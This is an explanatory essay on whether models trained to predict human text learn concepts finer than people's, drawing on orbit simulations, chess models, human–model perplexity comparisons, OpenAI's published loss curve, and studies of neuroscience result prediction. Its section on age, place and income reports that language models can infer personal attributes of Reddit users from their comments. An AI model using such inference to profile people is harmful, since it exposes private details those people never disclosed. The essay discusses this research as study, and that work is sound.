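The Othello and RRXOR studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The RRXOR probe tested for a distinction anywhere in the activations, and found that a transformer kept histories apart even when they had the same next-token probabilities. The Othello test measured which distinctions a model relied on when it learned something new. A model could well contain a fine distinction and still generalise by a coarser one.

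In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed. They first blamed the tokens, because two neighbouring bins start out as unrelated symbols and a model has to learn from the data that they are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

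Liu and colleagues made three changes, using a simpler dataset with one planet per sun:

- They replaced the tokens with plain numerical coordinates and trained the model to minimise the squared error of its predictions.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.
- They varied how many past positions the model could use.

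The number of past positions determined what the model learned. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions a short time apart show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to calculate its next position with Newton's law. A model with a long record can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

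The model with the ellipse also predicted more accurately, because noise in any one position matters less when there are a hundred. So in this setting, training for accurate prediction with a long record led to Kepler's description, and the researchers obtained Newton's only by withholding most of the data. This makes it somewhat more plausible that a model trained on Brahe's journal would find the ellipse, although Brahe observed from a moving Earth and the simulations placed the sun at the centre. Language models also have long contexts, which on this evidence would favour learning regularities across the whole record over learning the mechanism that produced it.

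It is less clear how far the repair carries over to language models, which have to work with tokens and don't minimise squared error. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't repeat the test in which the model had to apply the force to a new task. They looked for ellipses and forces, which Kepler and Newton had already described, so the probes would have missed a quantity that the model tracked but no physicist has thought of.

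### Chess players' skill and mistakes

In chess, people produce the data, their strength is measured precisely, and computer programs can identify nearly every mistake. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models with 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the transcripts of 16 million human games. The transcripts listed the moves but did not show the board or state the rules.

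A linear probe on the larger model identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random parameters. Another probe was 90.5% accurate at distinguishing players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model had inferred a hidden property of the players, their playing strength, presumably because strong and weak players choose different moves.

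Karvonen then changed the model's estimate of skill by adding a vector to its activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Random moves resemble bad play, so the unaltered model may have been predicting how bad players would continue. In ordinary games the gain was small, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the vector cut the win rate to 11.9%. The model therefore used its estimate of skill to choose moves, though chess players already measure skill.

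Other models are trained to predict the moves people play, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that were each trained on players in one rating band and predicted best near that band. A separate network predicted whether a player was about to blunder, and did so significantly better than simpler methods. *Maia-2* (2024) combined the nine networks into one that takes both players' ratings into account. It gave the moves people played a higher probability than the older networks did, with the largest improvement on blunders and other errors. Some of the mistakes that seemed random under the older networks were therefore partly predictable.

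Earlier moves in a game also help predict a player's next move. *Otter* (2026) reports that including the last 20 moves raised a model's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5.24 percentage points. The current position is almost all one needs to find the best move, so most of this gain must come from information about the players, such as their plans. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The paper's own model, Maia-3, which also uses past positions, predicted 57.1% of the moves correctly, and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. GPT-3.5, a general language model that could use the history of the game, predicted 53.7%. No model could reach 100%, because even the same player may choose different moves in the same position.

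A model that predicts a beginner's blunder might fail to represent the threat that the beginner overlooked, or it might represent the threat and predict that the beginner will ignore it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on Maia-2, using more than a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder when given a low player rating and the best move when given a high one. Their probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate, and this accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

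Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's output layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions the layer hadn't trained on. The internal state therefore already held most of the information needed for the better move when the model predicted the blunder. They had chosen positions that the model could solve at its highest rating, so they didn't test positions it can't solve at any rating.

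This resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who can play a person's errors without being prone to them. It also shows that whether a model's variables are finer depends on which human it is compared with. Maia-2 distinguishes positions that a beginner treats as the same, so its variables are finer than the beginner's. But all 172 concepts came from human chess knowledge, and the study could not detect a concept outside that list. Monroe and colleagues report that Chessformer models, some trained on human games and others on games an engine played against itself, represent "lesser-known patterns" as well as familiar ones such as forks and pins. Such a pattern in a model trained only on human games would be relevant here, although "lesser-known" implies that some players know it.

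The order in which a model reads a chess game also affects what it learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Starting with the final position made prediction harder, because the model had to infer the moves that led to it. These models had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they were about as good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. With little computation, the difference disappeared. The result fits the argument that texts which give an outcome before its causes demand more of a predictor. It also shows that when models are trained on different data, the one with the higher loss can have the richer representation.

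### Better play than the training games

*Transcendence* reports the chess result that looks most like a model going beyond its human sources. Its 50-million-parameter models learned from games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always picks its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above the level of its training games.

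A majority vote can account for an improvement this large because it cancels out the mistakes that players don't share. A player who blunders on 5% of moves has only a $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder, while a model that avoids most of these blunders could play nearly the whole game without one. The paper's measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature increased the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but most of the benefit came from a few positions where it helped a lot.

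The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, a predictor can outperform the best player in the group only at low temperature. One assumption is that every player is equally likely to have produced the move in any position. In that case, a perfect predictor that picks moves in proportion to their probabilities does as well as a player drawn at random from the group, so it can't do better than the best player.

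The model limited to 1500 failed, which supports the same account. In the positions common enough to compare, its training games varied less than those of the weaker groups, so there were fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. The paper suggests that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with random errors added. Stronger players presumably know things that averaging over weaker players wouldn't reveal.

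*Transcendence* describes its result as the removal of errors and says it offers no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways for a model to outperform any one of its sources. It can draw on each expert in the area that expert knows best, or combine knowledge that different experts hold separately. Neither requires knowledge that the contributors lack. The taxonomy leaves out what it calls skill discovery, the case in which a model would be most likely to need a concept that none of its sources had.

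## People and models compared at predicting text

For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the hidden variables, but researchers can give a person and a model the same passage and see which predicts it better. Measurements of human prediction go back to *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a reader guess each character of an unfamiliar text until they got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the reader got 79 right on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

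Shannon wanted to know how many bits of information a character of English carries. He had a reader guess each character of a text until the guess was right, and imagined an identical twin who would make the same guesses. Given only the number of guesses for each character, the twin could recover the whole text by guessing that many times. Most of the numbers are 1, so they take far fewer bits to send than the letters would. With 100 characters of context, Shannon put the answer between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

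Shannon could give only a range because people's guesses show how they rank the possible characters, not how probable they think each one is. A reader who guesses "e" first may be 30% sure of it or 99% sure. Thomas Cover and Roger King avoided this problem in 1978 by having people bet on the next character, and arrived at about 1.3 bits per character. Shannon's range is too wide for comparing people with models. A token of web text has about 4.5 characters, so his range corresponds to a perplexity between about 6.5 and 58 per token. A model with a perplexity of 30 could be much better or much worse than his readers.

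### Sixty people against GPT-3

A comparison often cited after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 put human perplexity at about 12 and the model's at 20.5. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study in which judges rated how human various sentences seemed but did not predict any text. The study fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it far beyond the best of them to estimate human perplexity.

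Shlegeris and colleagues paid 60 people $30 an hour to play a game of predicting web text. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group. Each player worked through a random piece of a web page, guessing the single most likely next token and seeing the true one before guessing again. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, was more accurate than every player.

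The players may have lost partly because they didn't know how the text was divided into tokens. A player who expects "unhappily" has to know whether it is one token or several. The website accepted only tokens as answers, and the researchers left out the 6.3% of questions whose answers nobody could type, such as line breaks. They also compared players and models on whole-word tokens alone, which made up 62% of the data. This narrowed the gap considerably, but they couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing the token problem, because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate far better than people do.

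Some of the models might have seen the test pages in training, so the researchers also tested them on another large collection of text, only part of which the models had trained on. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, was right on 57.9% of tokens in passages it had trained on and 58.0% in passages it hadn't. Memorised pages therefore probably explain very little of the gap.

Lack of practice is a harder objection to answer, because nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens, whereas a Go champion who loses to a program has trained for years and defeated thousands of rivals. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. Five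 hours is too short to show what years of training would do. Still, a player would have to nearly double the average score to match GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and later models predict better.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

A single guess doesn't reveal the probabilities that determine the log loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to compare tokens in pairs. If $h(x\mid c)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$ in context $c$, and $y$ is the true next token, then

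$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose that only "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa" could follow "She made a cup of", and that the true word is "tea". A person judges coffee to be as likely as tea, and cocoa to be half as likely. The ratios to tea, including tea's own, are 1, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 2.5, so the person's probability for "tea" is 1/2.5, or 40%, and the log loss is 1.32 bits.

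With the real vocabulary, each context would need some 50,000 comparisons. The researchers instead used GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, to generate about ten alternatives for each context. It mostly generates likely tokens, which make up most of the sum, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for how often it generates each token. A player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from GPT-2-small. The player then estimated the probability that a particular candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 options ranging from 1% to 99%. The researchers collected 1,640 comparisons on 120 contexts.

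By this estimate, people had a much higher perplexity than GPT-2-small. But the estimate can be too high or too low. The method assumes that all players assign the same probabilities, and with few alternatives per context it tends to miss tokens that a person wrongly considers likely, which makes people look better at predicting than they are. When the researchers tested the method on models whose true loss they knew, its estimates were up to 0.5 bits too low, even with about 40 alternatives. They considered this error acceptable because the gap between people and models was much larger.

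The game may also have understated how well people predict text. It used a complicated scoring rule to stop players from simply spotting which word a language model would write, and some players found the rule hard to understand. Others may have understood the text well but been bad at giving probabilities. Suppose a player picks the right one of two tokens 90% of the time. If she always says she is 90% sure, her log loss is 0.47 bits per comparison, but if she always says 99%, it is 0.68 bits, even though she knows just as much about the text. The researchers conclude that they can't measure human perplexity precisely but have reasonable evidence that it is high. After peer review, one of them called the original results slightly overstated but remained confident that people do much worse than even the smallest models in practical use.

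GPT-2 predicts text better than people who write far better than it does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor needs probabilities for all the plausible ones. A model therefore has to learn features that don't affect a text's coherence, such as whether a website prefers "percent" or "per cent". They relate their result to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's conjecture that models become harder to understand once they pass human level. But spelling preferences and the frequency of surnames are familiar kinds of information, and knowing more of them could account for the entire gap between 29% and 56%.

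### Pauses and rereading

People also predict words when nobody asks them to, and their eyes stay longer on a word they didn't expect. Researchers therefore try to predict reading times from a model's surprisal, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to a word. If readers spent an extra 5 milliseconds on a word for each bit of surprisal (an invented rate), they would spend an extra 10 milliseconds on a word with a probability of 1/4 and an extra 30 on one with a probability of 1/64. The more closely a model's probabilities match readers' expectations, the better they should predict reading times.

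In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that, across five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, those with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, fitted human reading times worse. The larger models predicted too little reading time for names and too much for words like "would" and "although".

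Oh and Schuler suspect that this happens because larger models memorise more of their training text. If the full name of the chemist Dorothy Crowfoot Hodgkin appears many times in a large model's training text, the model may give "Hodgkin" a probability of 95% after "Crowfoot", a surprisal of less than 0.1 bits, while many readers have never heard of her and slow down. The errors on "would" and "although" probably follow from those on names. A single rate converts bits into milliseconds for every word, so a rate high enough to compensate for the low surprisal on names will overestimate the pauses on other words. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* similarly attributes the worsening fit to models' better memory.

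Many of the errors occurred on names, where the larger models' advantage is that they have read more. If the models had diverged from human readers because they drew distinctions nobody has a word for, the errors could have occurred anywhere. This is useful evidence about how models predict text better than people do.

A second mismatch involves rereading. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people first take the dog to be what the hiker found, and they have to start again when they reach "was". *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a US National Science Foundation summary of research it supported, describes an eye-tracking experiment with such sentences. Models from several families predicted fairly well how long people paused on an unexpected word when they kept reading forwards, but badly underestimated how much people reread. The ambiguity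 made people about 92% more likely to look back from the key word and 102% more likely from the word after it, while the models predicted increases of at most 8% and 21%. It also added 584 milliseconds of rereading, and the models predicted at most 29.

A model that gave the word a lower probability could hardly close that gap. At 5 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 584 milliseconds would need about 117 bits of surprisal, or a probability of about one in $10^{35}$ for an ordinary "was". The readers seem to be doing something that the probability of the next word doesn't capture, such as abandoning one reading of the sentence and building another. A model may have kept both readings open from the start. People and models would then process the sentence differently, but this wouldn't require them to have different concepts, since any grammar book describes both readings.

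### Falling loss on OpenAI's code

The 2022 study compared people with models that are now very weak. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's more recent base models and proposed it as a shared measure of progress for different developers. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These are natural logarithms, so the geometric mean probability assigned to the true token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the recent model.

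Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a mundane explanation as the default. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster fall reflects OpenAI catching up and would probably not continue at the same rate.

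The test text is OpenAI's own code, kept out of training, and code is much more predictable than most writing. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 on this code is a perplexity of 2.7, whereas GPT-J had a perplexity of 12.5 on the mixed collection that Shlegeris and colleagues used to check for memorised pages. The models and tokens differ, but much of the gap must come from the text. The human scores from 2022 come from web pages, so they can't serve as a baseline for OpenAI's chart. Neither overfeed.news nor Raschka gives a human score on the code itself. A baseline would depend heavily on who took the test, because an engineer who had worked on the code would recognise function names that an equally good programmer from another company wouldn't.

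Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. One concern about the chart is that newer models train on more code. Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters by measuring the log-perplexity of 19 downloadable base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. He adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Models that did well on one mix also tended to do well on the others, although the agreement was weaker between individual datasets. OpenAI's newer models therefore likely predict ordinary prose better too, though perhaps by a different amount.

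Mowshowitz raises two further problems. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can get a higher loss per token without predicting the text any worse. The set of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz still doubts that the recent fall is an artefact. He notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

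Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that a limit on AI development shouldn't rest on loss alone, because reinforcement learning has made models much more capable with almost no change in loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays some of the evidence. OpenAI's o1 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o and o3 but a capability score between theirs, at 142.5. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. He also expects a limit on loss to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems.

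These objections mean that loss can fail to reflect a finer variable. If reinforcement learning taught a model a distinction that no mathematician had drawn, the base model's loss would not change. According to overfeed.news, written reasoning doesn't affect the loss either, so the loss also doesn't reflect any distinction that a model draws only while working through a problem step by step.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and Larsen and colleagues list this among the challenges that Pachocki himself names. Some of the remaining 0.76 comes from arbitrary choices, such as whether a programmer called a variable "count" or "total", and no predictor could remove all of that. If the lowest possible loss were 0.75, today's models would already have found nearly every useful distinction in the code. If it were 0.3, more than half of the 0.76 would come from regularities they haven't learned.

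### Four ways to save a hundred bits

Suppose a new model encodes a text of ten million tokens in 100 fewer bits than the old one, which lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. It could have saved these 100 bits in at least four ways. The last row of the table uses the two groups of writers who differ in how often they choose "maybe" over "perhaps". Telling the groups apart saves 0.147 bits per choice.

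| What improved | Example | Saving each time | Times needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider knowledge | A rare surname goes from a probability of 1/2048 to 1/2 | 10 bits | 10 |
| Longer memory | A character last named thirty pages ago goes from 1/8 to 1/2 | 2 bits | 50 |
| Better calibration | A prediction that is right 90% of the time goes from 99% to 90% | 0.21 bits | 480 |
| A finer variable | The model separates the two groups of writers | 0.147 bits | 680 |

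The log loss is the same in all four cases because it is an average, and improvements on different tokens can produce the same average. The loss can also fall while some predictions get worse. A model could become slightly better at predicting commas and stop making a distinction that only kidney specialists make, and its loss would still fall, because commas are much more common than mentions of kidney disease.

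In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues followed OPT models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters through their training. At a given perplexity, models of all sizes were improving most on a similar subset of tokens, while the loss on the rest had stalled or had risen before falling again. Within one family of models, then, the total loss is a fairly good guide to which words a model is learning to predict. But it doesn't show whether a model predicts "insulin" better because it has memorised a common phrase or because it has inferred the patient's disease.

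Some of the four sources of the new model's advantage can be tested separately. If a researcher shows both models only the last 500 tokens of each passage and the advantage disappears, it probably came from longer memory. If adjusting the old model's confidence without changing its ranking of tokens lets it catch up, the advantage came from better calibration. Testing on texts about invented people and places would remove much of the advantage of knowing more names.

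The results would still be hard to add up, because the sources of a model's advantage overlap. A model may need thirty pages of context to work out which group a writer belongs to. Cutting the context would then also remove the benefit of the finer variable, and the researcher would attribute that loss to memory. Similarly, a model may need wide medical knowledge before it can split type 2 diabetes into five groups.

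Even if a researcher excluded memory, calibration and knowledge of names, the new model's lead might come from a more precise estimate of a familiar variable. For example, it might give type 1 diabetes a probability of 95% where the old model gave 60%. Two models can also make identical predictions using different concepts. One could track five kinds of type 2 diabetes, while the other predicted the next words directly from particular laboratory results. If both gave every token the same probability, their losses would match on every note, even though only the first represented the five kinds as a variable.

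## What models infer about authors, mistakes and experimental results

Two models with the same loss can have different concepts, so it helps to look at hidden causes one at a time. Three kinds appear in the arguments for finer variables: the author's identity, the author's mistakes, and events in the world, such as the result of an experiment. Researchers who know the answer can check a model's guess about each kind, and in some studies people also guess from the same text.

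Suppose a model correctly infers from a few posts that their writer lives in Melbourne, which most readers cannot tell. The model may group writers in a way that nobody has thought of. It may have learned more about Melbourne than most readers know, in terms that any resident would understand. Or it may use a surface cue, such as a forum's name, that reveals the city without any real inference about the writer. All three could produce a superhuman score, but only the first would show that prediction rewards variables finer than any human's.

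### Age, place and income

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight facts about each user, including age, location and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of 1,066 facts, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers, as any Melbourne driver could, that the commuter is in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

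The study can't show that GPT-4 is better than people, because the researchers made the answer key themselves by reading the profiles. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. When a second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data, the two agreed on 222 of the 246 facts (90%) that both were fairly sure of. GPT-4 was therefore probably about as accurate as a careful reader with a search engine. It may have done better than such a reader on some of the 51 facts that the researchers could infer only from a forum's name, because it got many of these from the comments alone.

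GPT-4's errors also suggest that it drew on wide knowledge. It generally did worse on the facts that the researchers found harder, except for a group that people typically had to look up, such as where a local drink comes from. It did better on these than on facts that the researchers rated slightly easier but that required more reasoning. One would expect this pattern from a model that has read widely and uses ordinary concepts. However, the answer key contains only facts that a person could infer, so the test leaves out the cases in which a finer variable would help most.

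Surface cues explain part of the result. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The remaining accuracy must come from less direct clues, such as regional slang. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can often predict a Reddit user's country, gender or personality type better than a naive guess. These classifiers used numerical summaries of the comments from an embedding model, which had already extracted much of the useful information. Their accuracy also depended on the forum, so some of the signal may come from what people discuss rather than how they write.

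GPT-4 had been through chat training, so these results don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction. Asking for facts in words also limits what a study can find. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4 that inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, with reported accuracies between 85% and 100%. Few people would list that many facts about a stranger, but the system had to express each one in English, so it could only report distinctions that people can describe.

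### Recognising who wrote a text

Style is a more promising place to look for distinctions that people don't make, because readers often recognise a writer without being able to say how. It also affects the training loss directly. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the books of eight authors and trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each author's work. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The researchers told the authors apart using only the predictions of these base models.

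A model could recognise an author by learning their favourite subjects and characters. The researchers also tested the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, and their method attributed it to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Both authors wrote about Oz, so the setting alone is unlikely to explain the result. The study shows that models can recognise an author, but not that they do so better than experts, because it didn't ask people to identify the authors and literary scholars had already studied who wrote this book.

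Many slight habits can together identify a writer, even if no reader would notice any one of them. Suppose a writer is slightly more likely than others to begin a sentence with "But", to write "upon", or to leave out a comma, and that each habit found in a text raises the odds that this writer wrote it by 10%. If the habits are independent, 40 of them multiply the odds by about 45, and 73 by about 1,000. A model can combine 73 small pieces of evidence far more easily than a person can.

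A variable for the combination of these habits may be no finer than the ones humans use, since each habit is easy to describe and "text by Ruth Plumly Thompson" is an ordinary category. The variable would be more unusual if it also grouped together writers whom no critic had connected, but identifying the right author doesn't require such a group.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence that ordinary descriptions capture part of what identifies a writer. Zhang and Zhang combined measurements of style with a language model's written reasoning to identify who wrote news articles, and they report high accuracy. They then used this reasoning to write instructions for rewriting the articles. The rewriting made the writers harder to identify while keeping the meaning. If the model had relied entirely on features it couldn't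 put into words, instructions based on its explanation should have helped very little. But the rewriting may have accidentally removed other features too, and any remaining identification could depend on features the explanation left out.

### Continuing a writer's mistakes

To predict flawed text well, a model has to track both the truth and what the writer is likely to write. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further to predict publicly available code. When the code before a new problem contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. The gap was larger for larger models, and it persisted when the prompt also asked for correct code.

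Codex was still a pure predictor, and log loss rewards predicting more mistakes after buggy code, since a programmer who has already made several will probably make more. The larger models may have been better at inferring that the programmer was careless. But people already have the concept of carelessness, and a model could get the same result by copying patterns from the buggy code without representing the programmer at all.

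In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the correct answer inside models that were about to repeat an error. They gave the models a series of solved examples, some with wrong answers, followed by a new question, and read a provisional answer at each layer. In the early layers, the models behaved similarly whether the examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer, wrong examples made the provisional answers progressively less accurate. Some attention heads in the late layers copied false information from the examples, and disabling these heads reduced the effect.

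So a model can contain information that points to the right answer and still output the wrong one. The copying heads support the surface-cue explanation, because a model can repeat wrong labels without representing what whoever wrote them believed. The chess model that predicts beginners' blunders is better evidence of a separate representation of the truth, since retraining only its output layer recovered most of the better moves.

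A model's answer sometimes gives no sign that the model distinguishes a false belief from the truth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best of the models tested, all now very old, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model may repeat a misconception because it has learned that web pages usually do, or because it has no better answer, and the output is the same in both cases.

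In all three studies, the researchers knew what the mistake was before they tested the model. A model might predict typing errors from a kind of tiredness that nobody has described, but experiments designed around familiar mistakes wouldn't find it.

### Materials that nobody had tested

Experimental results depend on the world as well as on the people who describe it, so they could reveal variables that no author had in mind. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to find such variables. It trained Word2vec, a much simpler system than a language model, on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. Word2vec represents each word by a list of numbers (200 in this paper) and adjusts them to predict which words appear nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar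 numbers.

The researchers looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity. They took materials that had never appeared in the same abstract as "thermoelectric" or a related word, and ranked them by how closely their numbers matched those for "thermoelectric". To test whether this ranking would have predicted later discoveries, they repeated it for 18 cutoff years, each time using only earlier abstracts. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within five years. The top five candidates from abstracts before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which turned out to be one of the best.

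The advantage was much smaller against a better baseline. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that their electrons can't have. The top 50 were three times as likely as random materials with a band gap to be studied as thermoelectrics. Scientists choose which materials to study, so this test partly measures whether Word2vec can predict their interests. Separate physics calculations suggest that it can also identify promising materials. Its top ten candidates had an average power factor, one measure of thermoelectric quality, 3.6 times that of all the candidates.

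Tshitoyan and colleagues could trace how the predictions arose. CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, was likely to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", and these words were close to "thermoelectric". Materials scientists use these concepts, but none can read 3.3 million abstracts and keep track of how every material relates to each concept. Broader knowledge of how materials relate to ordinary concepts therefore explains the result well. The model represents each material with 200 unnamed numbers, but its predictions don't seem to depend on anything a materials scientist couldn't describe. The study had no human baseline, so we don't know how many of the same materials a panel of experts would have picked.

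### The real abstract and the altered one

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared models with experts. The researchers took abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and had neuroscientists change the results in 200 of them, for instance by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or switching the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stayed the same. Models and experts had to pick the real abstract over the altered one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

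The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on the question was in the top fifth raised the human average to 66.2%. Base models did better than chat-trained versions of the same models, which is unusually direct evidence that next-token prediction was enough for this performance.

Luo and colleagues checked for memorised text in several ways. They compared each abstract's perplexity with how well zlib, a file-compression program, could compress it. Text that zlib compresses badly but a model predicts very well has probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts didn't. But this check is weak for scientific papers, because papers known to be in the training data often looked the same as papers known not to be. The models also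 did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints before training ended.

The most convincing check was to train models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, so that no 2023 abstract could be in the training data. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. These models were trained almost entirely on text by human scientists, without reinforcement learning. This seems to be the clearest case in which a model trained only to predict human writing did better than experts at inferring something about the world.

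The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they weren't relying only on awkward phrasing in those sentences. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the results sentences with ones from other papers in the same subfield, although some of the benefit of context remained. The models were therefore combining information about the particular study with general knowledge of the field.

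But surface cues could also come from the rest of the abstract. Scientists write their abstracts after they know the results, and may introduce a study differently depending on what they found. If a drug improved memory, the abstract's first sentence is more likely to mention the need for treatments. A model could learn such habits without learning anything about the brain. The neuroscientists saw the same sentences, but they hadn't been trained to predict every word of thousands of abstracts.

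The models and experts also had difficulty with different abstracts. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. This could mean that the models use distinctions that neuroscientists don't, but the gap could also have more ordinary causes. The 171 experts each judged six of the 200 abstracts, so each abstract had only about five answers, too few to measure its difficulty reliably. The models were also trained on much of the same text, while each neuroscientist knows a different part of the field.

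In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained the same three sizes of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. These models did as well on the test as those trained on the forward text, despite higher perplexity. On this basis, they warn against treating success on language tasks as evidence of human-like processing. The result is much weaker evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because "supmacoppih" can play the same role in reversed text as "hippocampus" does in ordinary text.

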